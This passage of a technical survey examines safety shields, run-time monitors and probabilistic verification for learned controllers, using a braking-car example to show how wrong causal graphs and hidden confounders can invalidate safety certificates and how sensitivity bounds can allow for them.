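A shield that blocks an action needs a safe one to replace it with. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a train that must stop before a given point on the track. The train may brake in any control cycle, but it may accelerate only if it could still stop in time after accelerating for a full cycle. The engineers prove this rule safe in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They then derive from the rule a monitor that checks each proposed action and a fallback that brakes as hard as possible.

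For a car that coasts at speed v, decides every T seconds and can decelerate at B, the corresponding condition is

gap ≥ vT + v²/(2B)

At 15 metres per second, with one decision per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 15 + 22.5 = 37.5 metres. If the gap is smaller, the fallback controller brakes regardless of the network's output.

The proof leaves the braking strength B as a symbol, so it holds for any positive value. Feng and colleagues use this to let a shield become less restrictive as it gathers measurements. Engineers prove the rule once for all permitted values of the unknown quantities, and the system supplies bounds on those quantities as it runs. A tighter bound can enlarge the set of states that count as safe but never shrink it.

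Suppose measurements of the braking strength average 5 metres per second squared, and each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the lower bound on braking strength may have a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a single measurement gives a bound of only about 2.6, and the car needs a gap of 58 metres. Averaging 25 independent measurements raises the bound to about 4.5 and reduces the gap to 40 metres.

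Each such inference uses up part of a total permitted chance of error, typically about one in a million. When too little is left, the shield keeps its existing bounds. Feng and colleagues also forbid the system from choosing measurements by their values, because it could otherwise keep only the favourable ones. For the same reason, it may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

Parametric proofs work well against mechanism errors because they allow for unknown numbers in a known equation. They do not help if the equation omits a cause. The train gets its stopping point from the network's scheduler, whereas the car has to detect the queue itself. If the car fails to detect the queue, there is no gap to test against the condition, and the fallback never brakes.

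A train can fall back on braking, but other systems may have no simple safe action. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore use a second policy trained solely to avoid violations. The guarantee then holds only if the shield computes that policy's risk correctly, which again requires an accurate model or enough data.

### Performance against safety

How much reward an agent loses by using a shield depends on the task and on how well the engineers know the probabilities. The effects are large in two of Brorholt and colleagues' five tasks. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at every step. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in.

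| Task | Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | None | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | Adaptive | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity | Adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity | Exact probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

Giving up almost half the reward at the crossroads is clearly worthwhile if an unsafe episode means a crash. In the gravity task, about half of the lost reward comes from enforcing safety, since even a shield with exact probabilities loses it. The other half comes from having to learn the probabilities, so better data could recover much of it.

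Shortening a shield's lookahead also recovers reward, but it reduces safety. At the crossroads, a shield with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield.

### Monitoring the model's assumptions

A run-time monitor can check whether the model still fits the system as it operates. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from a verified model and proves them correct. A controller monitor checks each action before the machine carries it out. A model monitor compares the states before and after each step and raises an alarm if the model does not permit the transition. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the comparison focuses on the behaviour the proof relies on, so the machine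 need not follow an exact predicted path.

Such a monitor can detect weak brakes, a jump in a sensor reading or a vehicle that moves faster than the model allows, but the alarm may come too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 37.5 metres from a queue, on an icy road where it can decelerate at only 2.5 metres per second squared, not the 5 in the model. The controller monitor permits one more second of coasting, which leaves 22.5 metres and gives no information about the brakes. The car then brakes fully. A second later, the model monitor raises the alarm because the car's speed is 12.5 metres per second instead of the predicted 10. Only 8.75 metres remain, and the car hits the queue at 10.6 metres per second.

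*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) reduces this danger by starting with several candidate models. The system takes only actions that are safe in all of them, and drops a candidate when its model monitor detects a transition the candidate does not permit. With candidates for dry and icy roads, the car would start braking 60 metres from the queue. If the first second of braking showed that the road was dry, the car could coast again until the gap shrank to 20 metres, the distance the condition requires at its new speed of 10 metres per second. One version of the algorithm favours safe actions that distinguish between candidates, such as an early test of the brakes.

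Fulton and Platzer proved that the system stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. They tested the method on adaptive cruise control in which an unknown factor changed the effect of the controller's commands. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method that used a single model.

If no candidate is accurate, the theorem does not apply. Once the published algorithm had dropped the last candidate, it would treat every action as safe, because no model would remain to rule any out. Engineers would have to add a rule that activates a fallback when no candidates remain. Even when one candidate is accurate, some inaccurate ones may survive indefinitely because no transition distinguishes them from it.

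The missing queue is harder to detect than ice. While the car coasts, its speed and position change exactly as the model predicts, whether or not there is a queue ahead. The first recorded variable that the queue affects is the collision. Even a collision does not contradict the model, which gives it a probability of 0.37%.

A monitor for this error would have to count collisions over many encounters. The counts would come from the controller's own actions, so they could reveal confounding that doesn't show in the drivers' logs. If the model were right, the probability of three or more collisions in 100 encounters would be only about 0.6%, so three is a reasonable alarm threshold. At the true rate, the third collision comes after 144 encounters on average. Near misses are more common than collisions and could give an earlier warning, but the model would have to predict how often they should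 occur.

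## What a wrong causal graph does to a proof

A run-time monitor can eventually detect the missing queue by counting collisions, but a verifier that receives the wrong graph has no means of detecting it. In the earlier check of ten encounters, the graph without the queue gave "always coast" a collision risk of 3.6%, below the limit of 5%. Even the worst case within the confidence interval was only 4.4%. If the model includes the queue, with a 20% chance of one at each encounter, the recursion becomes

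xₙ = 0.0208 + 0.9792 · xₙ₋₁

The risk passes 5% at the third encounter and reaches 19.0% at the tenth.

Every step in the proof of 3.6% is still valid on the smaller graph. In *Who Verifies the Graph?*, Rovai (2026) found that a causal verifier with a slightly wrong graph approved harmful actions and issued valid-looking certificates for them.

Researchers rarely state the assumption that fails here. Bareinboim and colleagues observe that the literature mostly takes for granted that the agent's knowledge matches the environment. According to *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026), common learning algorithms assume, as part of the definition of an MDP, that there are no hidden confounders. This assumption can easily fail in practice, for example when the people who produced the data could sense something the controller cannot.

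### The Markov property is a causal assumption

The figure of 19.0% assumes that a queue at one encounter has no bearing on the next. Suppose instead that the ten encounters lie on one commute. On a fifth of days there is a queue at all ten, and on the other days there is none. A car that always coasts then collides on 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1% of the days with queues and on 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 1.0% of the others:

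0.20 × 0.651 + 0.80 × 0.010 = 13.8%

The risk at the first encounter is 2.08% either way. If queues persist, it falls to 0.98% by the tenth encounter, because a car that has coasted safely through several encounters is probably on a clear road.

Both totals exceed 5%, but under a limit of 15% the verdict would depend on whether queues persist. Persistence can also increase the risk. Suppose near misses have the same probabilities as collisions, and the requirement allows at most a 5% chance of two or more near misses in ten encounters. The chance is 1.7% if queues are independent but 5.3% if they persist, because near misses then cluster on the same days.

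In the causal graph, persistence is an arrow from the queue at one encounter to the queue at the next. The braking MDP is correct once it contains the right probabilities if this arrow is absent, but if it is present, the next state depends on earlier encounters as well as the current recorded state, so the Markov property fails. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) draws the same distinction in general: the recorded variables still form an MDP if the hidden ones are drawn afresh at each step, but not if they persist. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) calls the two extremes memoryless and global confounders, and gives an accident in the middle of a medical treatment as an example of a memoryless one.

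*An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) describes the memoryless assumption as "likely to be violated in practice". It suggests adding records of the last few steps to the state, which works if earlier steps have no further influence.

A hidden confounder that persists from one encounter to the next leaves traces in the logs. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, hidden confounders are memoryless exactly when the recorded states have the Markov property, which analysts can test. If queues persisted in the braking example, about 2.1% of coasting cases would end in a collision when the driver had braked early at the previous encounter, compared with 0.13% when the driver had coasted there. With memoryless queues, both rates would be 0.37%. Finding no difference is therefore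 evidence against a persistent queue, but it doesn't rule out a memoryless one.

### An omitted hidden confounder

Omitting the queue distorts the risks of both actions, in opposite directions:

| Policy | Risk over ten encounters, graph without the queue | Actual risk, independent queues |
|---|---|---|
| Always coast | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Always brake early | 3.7% | 1.8% |

With a 5% limit, the verifier wrongly approves coasting. With a 3% limit, it rejects coasting but also early braking, which is safe enough. An action that experts reserve for dangerous situations looks riskier in their logs than it is, and one they reserve for safe situations looks safer.

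The better the drivers in the log, the more the logged collision rate underestimates the risk of always coasting. If drivers coasted toward only 1% of queues instead of 10%, the logged collision rate for coasting would fall from 0.37% to 0.13%, but a controller that always coasts would still collide in 2.08% of encounters.

The same mismatch between the logs and the controller affects safety certificates for control systems, as *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) points out.

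### A reversed arrow

Suppose that each log entry includes one speed reading, and the engineers assume that drivers chose their action in response to it. In fact, the car took the reading after the driver had acted, so the arrow should run from the action to the speed. In this made-up example there is no hidden confounder, drivers coast half the time, and the action affects the risk only through the speed:

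| | Coast | Brake early |
|---|---|---|
| Car is still fast after the action | 90% | 10% |
| Collision if it is fast | 4% | 4% |
| Collision if it is slow | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A car that always coasts collides in 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 3.62% of encounters, and one that always brakes early collides in 0.58%. On the graph with the reversed arrow, speed is a common cause of the action and the collision, so the engineers adjust for it by comparing coasting and braking at the same speed. Braking early prevents collisions only by lowering speed, so at the same speed the two actions are equally dangerous. Half of the logged readings are fast, so the adjustment formula gives 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 2.1% for both actions. Coasting therefore passes a limit of 3%, even though its actual collision rate is 3.62%.

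A reversed arrow can also produce the wrong causal mask. In de Haan and colleagues' dashboard example, the light comes on because the driver brakes. If the graph instead had an arrow from the light to the action, the mask would keep the light as an input. A verifier might then correctly prove that the network brakes whenever the light is on, but this would not show that it brakes for a pedestrian.

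### Adjusting for a common effect

Now suppose that the logs have a field for incident reports. The engineers take it to mean an earlier report about the same stretch of road, which could affect both the driver's choice and the danger, so they adjust for it. In fact, drivers file the report afterwards. They do so after every collision and after half of the uneventful cases of early braking, so the report is a common effect of the action and the outcome. To keep confounding out of the example, suppose that a coin toss determined the action in each of 20,000 encounters:

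| | Coast | Brake early |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Collisions, all with a report | 208 | 18 |
| Reports without a collision | 0 | 4,991 |
| Actual collision rate | 2.08% | 0.18% |
| Collision rate after adjusting for reports | 26.1% | 0.09% |

There is a report in 26.1% of encounters. Every coasting car with a report collided, so the adjustment formula assigns coasting a risk of 26.1%. Of the 5,009 early-braking cars with a report, 18 collided, so the formula assigns early braking a risk of 0.36% × 26.1% = 0.09%. The raw rates were correct, and adjusting for the report made both of them wrong. Under a limit of 0.1% per encounter, the verifier would approve early braking even though its actual risk is almost twice the limit.

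Data collection can have a similar effect. If an event recorder saved only the encounters with a report, every logged case of coasting would end in a collision.

### Missing and superfluous arrows

Missing arrows do particular damage to arguments from redundancy. Suppose a car has two queue sensors, each of which misses a queue with probability 0.001, and the car coasts toward a queue only if both miss it. If the graph contains nothing that links the two failures, the model multiplies their probabilities and gives one in a million. But suppose that 1% of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as heavy spray, that disables both. The probability that both fail is then

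0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000011

This is about one in 100,000, eleven times the figure from the wrong graph. If the requirement is at most one in 500,000, the proof succeeds with a twofold margin, even though the car's actual figure is more than five times the limit.

Adding a third sensor of the same kind lowers the calculated probability to one in a billion. The actual probability stays at about one in 100,000, because the spray disables all three. As with the two cars on an icy road, testing each sensor separately would not reveal the error. Even in joint tests of two sensors, both would fail only once in about 91,000 queues on average. Shared causes like spray make failures coincide more often than independence predicts, so leaving them out of the graph makes approval more likely.

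A missing arrow can also make a mechanism inaccurate. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) presents a method for choosing experiments to learn the mechanisms of a known graph. If the graph lacks one of a variable's causes, no choice of experiments can reduce the learned mechanism's error below the variation due to that cause. If the graph has an unnecessary arrow, the network can learn to give the extra input almost no weight. The paper ranks reversed arrows as the most damaging error, but only on theoretical grounds, because its experiment comparing the types of error ran out of memory.

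Simulations in *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) partly support this. All the methods tested performed worse as more arrows were missing or reversed, while extra arrows reduced performance only slightly.

Extra arrows in a causal graph can still prevent a conclusion. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) calculated bounds on an action's effect with a hidden confounder, using two variables that influence the outcome only through the action. With the correct graph, the effect lay between 0.01 and 0.41, so it was positive. Adding a false arrow from one of these variables to the outcome widened the range to between −0.23 and 0.59, and adding false arrows from both widened it to between −0.35 and 0.67. The wider bounds were valid but no longer showed whether the action raised or lowered the outcome.

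Engineers who are unsure whether the graph needs an arrow are therefore usually safer including it. One exception is an arrow into the action of a policy that imitates an expert, because the extra input can cause causal confusion.

### From an error per step to an error per run

If engineers can bound the error in the model's probabilities at each step, they can also bound the error in the computed risk of a whole run. Let ε be the largest difference, from any state, between the probabilities that the model and the real system give to the same set of next states. For the coasting car, ε = 0.0208 − 0.0037 = 0.0171.

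Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare two models by their overlap, which is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. After one encounter, the overlap for the coasting car is 0.0037 (collided) plus 0.9792 (not collided), which is 0.9829, or 1 − ε. At every further step, at least a share 1 − ε of the overlap remains, because wherever the models agree about the present state, they agree to that extent about the next one. After H steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)^H. The two risks can differ only by the probability outside the overlap, so

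|actual risk − calculated risk| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε

The last inequality holds because the chance of at least one disagreement in H steps cannot exceed the sum of the chances at each step.

For ten encounters, Hε is 0.171. The actual difference is 0.1896 − 0.0364 = 0.153, so the bound holds and is fairly close. For longer runs it becomes much looser:

| Encounters | Actual difference in risk | 1 − (1 − ε)^H | Hε |
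|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| 100 | 0.568 | 0.822 | 1.710 |

At 100 encounters, Hε exceeds 1, so it is useless as a bound on a probability. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, credit Bian and Abate with showing that the sharper bound covers every requirement that depends on a fixed number of steps. They also give a system for which this bound is exact, so it can't be tightened without further assumptions.

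For requirements without a time limit, the corresponding bound is ε times the average number of steps until the outcome is settled. It applies only if the states that can still lead to a failure are the same in the model as in reality. Suppose a single arrow is missing from the graph, and as a result a fault has probability zero at each step in the model when its real probability is one in a million. Then ε is only a millionth, but a system that runs forever is certain to fail eventually, even though it never fails in the model.

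To use Hε in a proof, engineers add it to the calculated risk. For the coasting car, the gap between 3.6% and the 5% limit allows an ε of about 0.14 percentage points per encounter. Sampling error in the logs is within that allowance, at about 0.08 points at the confidence level behind the 4.4% figure. The missing queue adds 1.71 points, twelve times the allowance, but the engineers cannot calculate this without knowing about the queue. A controller that keeps correcting deviations can tolerate some error at every step, but it cannot correct a collision, so here the errors accumulate.

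### Bounds on the loss from a wrong graph

A wrong graph can also lead engineers to choose the wrong policy. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the model is worse than the truly best policy by at most twice the model's largest error in evaluating any policy. In the braking example, a planner that has to use the same action in every encounter will pick coasting. The model's error is 1.71 percentage points for one of the two actions and smaller for the other, so the loss is at most 3.42 points. The actual loss is 2.08 − 0.18 = 1.90 points.

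More data would not reduce this loss, because a larger sample can shrink only the estimation error within the model. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) makes this point in a study of how to assign people to groups.

Other bounds refer to the graph directly. Cai and colleagues consider policies that use a causal graph to mask actions, and compare the policy for the graph in use with the policy for the true graph. Their bound on the loss is

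kR/(1 − γ)²

Here R is the largest possible size of a reward, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. k is the number of actions that at least one of the two graphs permits. Because k includes actions that both graphs permit, the bound stays above zero even when the graph is right.

The bound is also too loose to be useful. As long as either graph permits an action, k is at least 1. With γ = 0.99, the value in Cai and colleagues' experiments, the bound is at least 10,000R. But a policy's total discounted reward must lie between −100R and 100R, so no two policies can differ by more than 200R.

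The experiments give a better idea of how large graph errors are likely to be. In the simulated communications network, where the controller could intervene as it learned, one version of the system found about 83% of the true arrows, and about 15% of the arrows in its graph were false. Engineers who have only passive logs are unlikely to do better.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) bounds the expected number of invalid steps taken by a system that defends computer networks. The system learns a causal model from monitoring data and derives from it a graph of permitted steps in an investigation. Let ρ be the largest probability, at any step, that the system follows an arrow missing from the true graph. The expected number of invalid steps in a run of T steps is then at most ρT. If ρ = 0.01 and T = 20, the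 bound is 0.2.

The proof adds up the probabilities, so the value of the result depends on knowing ρ, which requires the true graph. The bound also counts only superfluous arrows. The braking graph with the single arrow A → C has none, so its error would be zero by an equivalent measure. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad state that their result is not a global safety proof and depends on the quality of the learned model.

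All of these bounds need a number (ε, k or ρ) for how much the model differs from reality. Engineers who could calculate it exactly would already know the true model and could verify the policy on that. To use the bounds, engineers need an upper limit on this number from a source other than the logs, such as an experiment or knowledge of how strongly a hidden variable can act.

Richens and Everitt prove the other direction, that good performance implies a good graph. In their simulations, the causal structure inferred from even fairly poor agents was much more accurate than random guessing.

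The graph reconstructed from an agent's decisions may lack weak influences, and a weak influence can determine the result of a proof about rare events. The shared cause of the two sensors' failures acts in only one in 100,000 encounters with a queue, so leaving it out of the graph would hardly affect an agent's average performance, but the cause makes it 11 times as likely that both sensors fail.

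## Guarantees that allow for hidden confounders

Engineers who suspect a hidden confounder but have no record of it can still compute the highest collision rate under any causal model consistent with the logs. If that rate is within the limit, the policy is safe whatever the confounder is. Statisticians call this approach partial identification. Like the earlier bounds on counterfactual probabilities, it gives the range of effects consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, rather than a single figure.

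### Bounds without assumptions about the confounder

Drivers coasted in 74,000 of the 100,000 logged encounters, and 272 of those ended in a collision. In the other 26,000 they braked early, so the logs do not show what coasting would have led to. It might have caused no collisions at all, or 26,000. Therefore

P(C, coast) ≤ P(C | do(coast)) ≤ P(C, coast) + P(brake early)

where P(C, coast) is the share of all encounters in which the driver coasted and collided. The same argument gives a range for early braking:

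| Policy | Lowest possible collision rate | Actual rate | Highest possible collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always coast | 0.27% | 2.08% | 26.3% |
| Always brake early | 0.10% | 0.18% | 74.1% |

A limit of 1% per encounter lies inside both ranges, so the logs are not enough to certify either policy or rule it out. The width of each range is the share of encounters in which drivers chose the other action, so more logs would not narrow it.

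### The marginal sensitivity model

Narrower bounds require a limit on how strongly the hidden variables can act. Ishikawa, He and Kanamori (2023), in *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference*, trace one such limit, the marginal sensitivity model, to a 2006 paper by Tan. It concerns the odds of an action, which are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. Let e be the share of all logged cases in which people took the action, and e(u) the share among cases in which the hidden variables had the value u. In the definition that Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use, the model assumes that for every u

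1/Λ ≤ [e(u)/(1 − e(u))] / [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Λ

With Λ = 1, people's choices depend on nothing hidden. Larger values allow more confounding.

In the driving logs, the odds of coasting are 0.74/0.26 = 2.85. When there is a queue they are 0.10/0.90 = 0.11, which is lower by a factor of 25.6. On a clear road they are 9, which is higher by a factor of 3.2. The true Λ is the larger factor, 25.6, but engineers cannot calculate it from logs that omit the queue.

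To see how Λ limits the risk, consider how many encounters each logged collision represents. Drivers coast toward one queue in ten, so each collision with a queue after coasting stands for ten that an always-coasting controller would have. On a clear road, each stands for 1/0.9. The 200 collisions with queues and the 72 others give 200 × 10 + 72/0.9 = 2,080, the true figure. Without a record of queues, the engineers have to give every collision the largest weight 1/e(u) that Λ permits, which is 1 + Λ(1/e − 1). The upper bound is then

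P(C, a) × (1 + Λ(1/e − 1))

At Λ = 25.6, the weight for coasting is 10, so the bound is 272 × 10 = 2,720 collisions in 100,000 encounters. Jin and colleagues give a formula for outcomes of any size, which reduces to this multiplication for rare yes-or-no outcomes. In the braking example, the simpler formula holds up to a Λ of about 260. Beyond that, the bounds stay at their assumption-free values.

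| Λ | Upper bound for always coasting | Upper bound for always braking early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 0.56% | 0.93% |
| 5 | 0.75% | 1.49% |
| 7.6 | 1.00% | 2.22% |
| 25.6 | 2.72% | 7.2% |
| No limit | 26.3% | 74.1% |

Under the 1% limit, the engineers can certify coasting for any Λ up to about 7.6. If they choose 5, their calculation is valid, but the certified car still collides at twice the permitted rate, because the guarantee holds only if the chosen Λ is large enough to cover the actual confounding.

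If the engineers choose the true value of 25.6, they correctly rule out coasting, but they also rule out early braking, the safe policy, whose actual risk is 0.18%. Values between about 3.2 and 7.6 are worse, because the engineers would certify coasting and refuse early braking.

Early braking does badly because it is the rarer action in the logs, so the same Λ allows each of its collisions a much larger weight. At Λ = 25.6 the weight can reach 74, which would require a hidden situation in which drivers brake early only 1.4% of the time, but they brake early at least 10% of the time even on a clear road. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids this problem with a more general form of the assumption, which limits 1/e(u) separately for each action. If the engineers know that drivers choose each action at least 10% of the time in every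 situation, no weight can exceed 10. The bounds are then 2.72% for coasting and 0.98% for early braking, so only early braking passes.

### Justifying the limit

Λ describes the effect of a variable that nobody recorded, so the engineers need to justify the value they choose. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each recorded variable in turn, measuring how much the odds of the action change, and assuming that the hidden variable changes them about as much.

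This could easily go wrong for the braking car. Suppose the logs record rain, which falls in 20% of encounters, and drivers coast 50% of the time in rain and 80% of the time in dry weather. Leaving out rain changes the odds of coasting by a factor of at most 2.8. With Λ = 2.8, the formula above bounds the risk of coasting at 0.54%, and the policy passes. But the queue is about nine times as influential as rain by this measure, because drivers react mainly to it.

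Jin and colleagues' second method sets Λ using results from another source. In a study of job training, officials had assigned eligibility at random, which gives separate bounds on the effect of training. They choose the smallest Λ at which the sensitivity model's bounds are at least as cautious as these. A safety proof, however, needs an upper limit on Λ, and this method gives only a lower one. If a trial showed that coasting causes collisions in 2.08% of encounters, Λ would have to be at least 18.9 to explain the logs, but it could be higher, and in this example it is.

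Engineers can also work backwards from the value of Λ at which the proof fails. For coasting, that value is 7.6, which corresponds to a situation in which drivers coast only 27% of the time. The certificate therefore holds unless drivers coast even less often in some unrecorded situation. Anyone who drives could name such a situation, but few people could judge whether 7.6 is a reasonable odds ratio.

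Limits on the outcome can be easier to defend than limits on drivers' choices. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* uses three parameters, which describe how strongly the hidden variable is related to the action, how strongly it is related to the outcome, and how common its values are. A variable that strongly affects drivers' choices but not the outcome causes no bias, and Λ alone ignores this. Suppose track tests show that a car that brakes early collides in at most 0.5% of encounters even in the worst situation. The engineers can apply this figure to the 74% of encounters in which drivers coasted:

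0.098% + 0.74 × 0.5% = 0.47%

Early braking then passes without any assumption about drivers. Coasting fails because its worst-case figure is 10%, which gives a bound of 2.87%. But the tests would have to cover the worst situation, and engineers who had never thought of queues might not include one.

### Sequences of decisions

In a confounded MDP, a hidden variable can influence both the logged action and what happens next. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a process in which the environment draws a hidden value at each step. The person or program that produces the data chooses an action based on the state and this hidden value, which both also affect the reward and the next state. The new controller receives only the state.

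A Bellman equation expresses the value of an action now in terms of the values of the states that may follow. Li and colleagues extend the assumption-free bound to such an equation. For the share of cases in which the logged action was the one under consideration, they use the logged rewards and next states. For the rest, they assume the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state. In terms of risk, if yₙ is the highest possible probability that an always-coasting car collides within n encounters, then

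yₙ = 0.74 × (0.0037 + 0.9963 · yₙ₋₁) + 0.26 × 1

The final 1 stands for a certain collision in every encounter in which the driver braked.

If the engineers assume a value of Λ instead, they can use its bounds for a single encounter at every step. With the true Λ of 25.6 and a queue that appears independently each time, coasting gives:

| Encounters | Lowest risk | Actual risk | Highest risk | Highest risk without a limit on Λ |
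|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28% | 2.08% | 2.72% | 26.3% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 19.0% | 24.1% | 95.3% |
| 100 | 24.1% | 87.8% | 93.7% | over 99.9% |

The gap between the lowest and highest risk grows from 2.4 percentage points at one encounter to 21 at ten and 70 at a hundred. Longer runs also reduce how much confounding can be allowed before a policy fails. With risk limited to 5% over ten encounters, coasting passes only up to Λ = 2.5 and early braking up to about 1.5.

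For problems with larger rewards and many possible next states, *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* gives the worst case in closed form. It is a weighted average of the mean outcome in the logs and the mean of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes (the worst 3.8% at Λ = 25.6). The formula is exact with two actions and a memoryless confounder (one drawn afresh at each step). With more actions, it remains valid but can be too cautious. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) obtains exact bounds for any number of actions by limiting the transition probabilities instead of people's choices.

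Both works assume a memoryless confounder, because the worst case is otherwise much harder to compute. This assumption excludes conditions that persist throughout treatment, such as diabetes. Lally, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models*, using a sepsis simulator in which 20% of patients are diabetic but the records omit their diabetes. They limit how far diabetes can shift the odds of each next state, and set the limit by hiding each recorded vital sign in turn. The limit is justified if no hidden variable has more influence than the most influential recorded one.

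Their calculation lets the hidden variable have a different effect at every step, although a real patient's condition would have a consistent effect, so the bound is valid but pessimistic. For ten recorded diabetic patients who received poor treatment, the guaranteed average improvement was 3.4 on a scale where death counts as −10 and discharge as 10, and the new policies achieved 7.4. For ten patients without diabetes, the guaranteed figure was −0.5 and the policies achieved 5.0. The results varied widely between patients, so twenty cases are weak evidence for the size of the gain.

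### Learning a policy from confounded data

A learner can also use the same bounds to choose the policy with the best worst-case performance. Li and colleagues trained a neural network this way on twelve Atari games. The network learned from recordings of a strong program that could see the whole screen, but parts of the screen were masked in the recordings. In Pong, the mask hid the opponent. The program hit the ball toward the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the masked recordings than they were, much as coasting does in the driving logs.

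| Game | Strong player, full screen | Standard learner, masked recordings | Worst-case learner, masked recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Average of 12 games (random play = 0, strong player = 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The worst-case learner beat the standard one in all twelve games and the strong player in seven. Li and colleagues suggest that the strong player relied on misleading parts of the screen. All learners trained for one million steps. A standard learner that played the masked games itself, without recordings, also did poorly in that time but usually began to improve after three million steps.

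These large gains do not guarantee safety. The network only approximates the worst-case values, and the sampling used to find the worst next state may miss it. The equation also favours the recorded player's most frequent actions, because the pessimistic term has less weight for them. In Atari, a strong player's frequent choices are usually good, which may account for part of the success. For the braking car, the same equation would rank coasting (worst case 26.3%) above early braking (worst case 74.1%).

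Jin and colleagues compare two rules for choosing between actions when Λ limits the confounding. The first picks the action with the better worst case. For the braking car, this means coasting at every Λ, because coasting's upper bound is always lower than early braking's. The second keeps a default action unless the worst case of the alternative is better than the best case of the default. With early braking as the default, the car would keep braking early at any Λ above about 1.03, whereas with coasting as the default it would keep coasting. When the data are this uninformative, the default determines the policy under the second rule, so engineers should choose it on grounds other than the logs.

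Jin and colleagues applied their method to two American social programmes. For job training, the ordinary analysis, which assumes no hidden confounders, recommends training almost everyone. As Λ grows, the robust method becomes more selective and favours people with more education but low previous earnings. For Head Start, a preschool programme, the ordinary analysis would enrol no children, while the robust method selects those from families with low incomes and less educated mothers. The Head Start change presumably comes from the first rule, because the requirement to beat the default's best case only gets stricter as Λ rises. Both applications show that allowing for confounding can change a recommendation substantially, but they don't show that the new recommendation is better.

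### Worst cases over several graphs

All these bounds allow for a hidden common cause, but they take the rest of the graph as given. Engineers who are unsure about other arrows can compute the risk under each plausible graph and use the highest. In the earlier example with the speed reading, the risk for coasting was 3.62% with the arrow in one direction and 2.1% with it in the other. Using the higher figure, engineers would correctly reject coasting under the 3% limit. An engineer who was unsure whether an incident report came before or after the encounter would use 0.18% for early braking instead of 0.09%, and would correctly reject it under the 0.1% limit.

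Adding simpler graphs to the set does not change the worst case. If the confounder has no effect, the graph with A → C and a two-headed arrow reduces to the graph with only A → C, so the worst case over both is still 26.3% for coasting. For the guarantee to hold, the set must also contain the true graph or one that includes it as a special case.

Even without hidden common causes, there are 25 causal graphs on three variables, 29,281 on five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) computes bounds for an equivalence class, which contains all graphs that imply the same independences among the recorded variables. Data can identify this class, so no expert has to list the graphs. But the paper notes that in earlier work on such bounds, the number of parameters to optimise grows exponentially with the number of variables. The class would also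 be uninformative for the braking car, since it contains graphs both with and without the hidden confounder.

*Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) lets the user supply a set of plausible DAGs (causal graphs without cycles) and searches that set by continuous optimisation, which extends more easily to larger graphs. For a safety proof, the search has to find the true worst case, because an optimiser that stops short of it will report a risk that is too low. Lally and colleagues raise the same concern about using gradient descent to tighten their sepsis bounds, and instead use a solver that is guaranteed to find the optimum of a simplified, more pessimistic problem.

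### Connecting the bounds to a verifier

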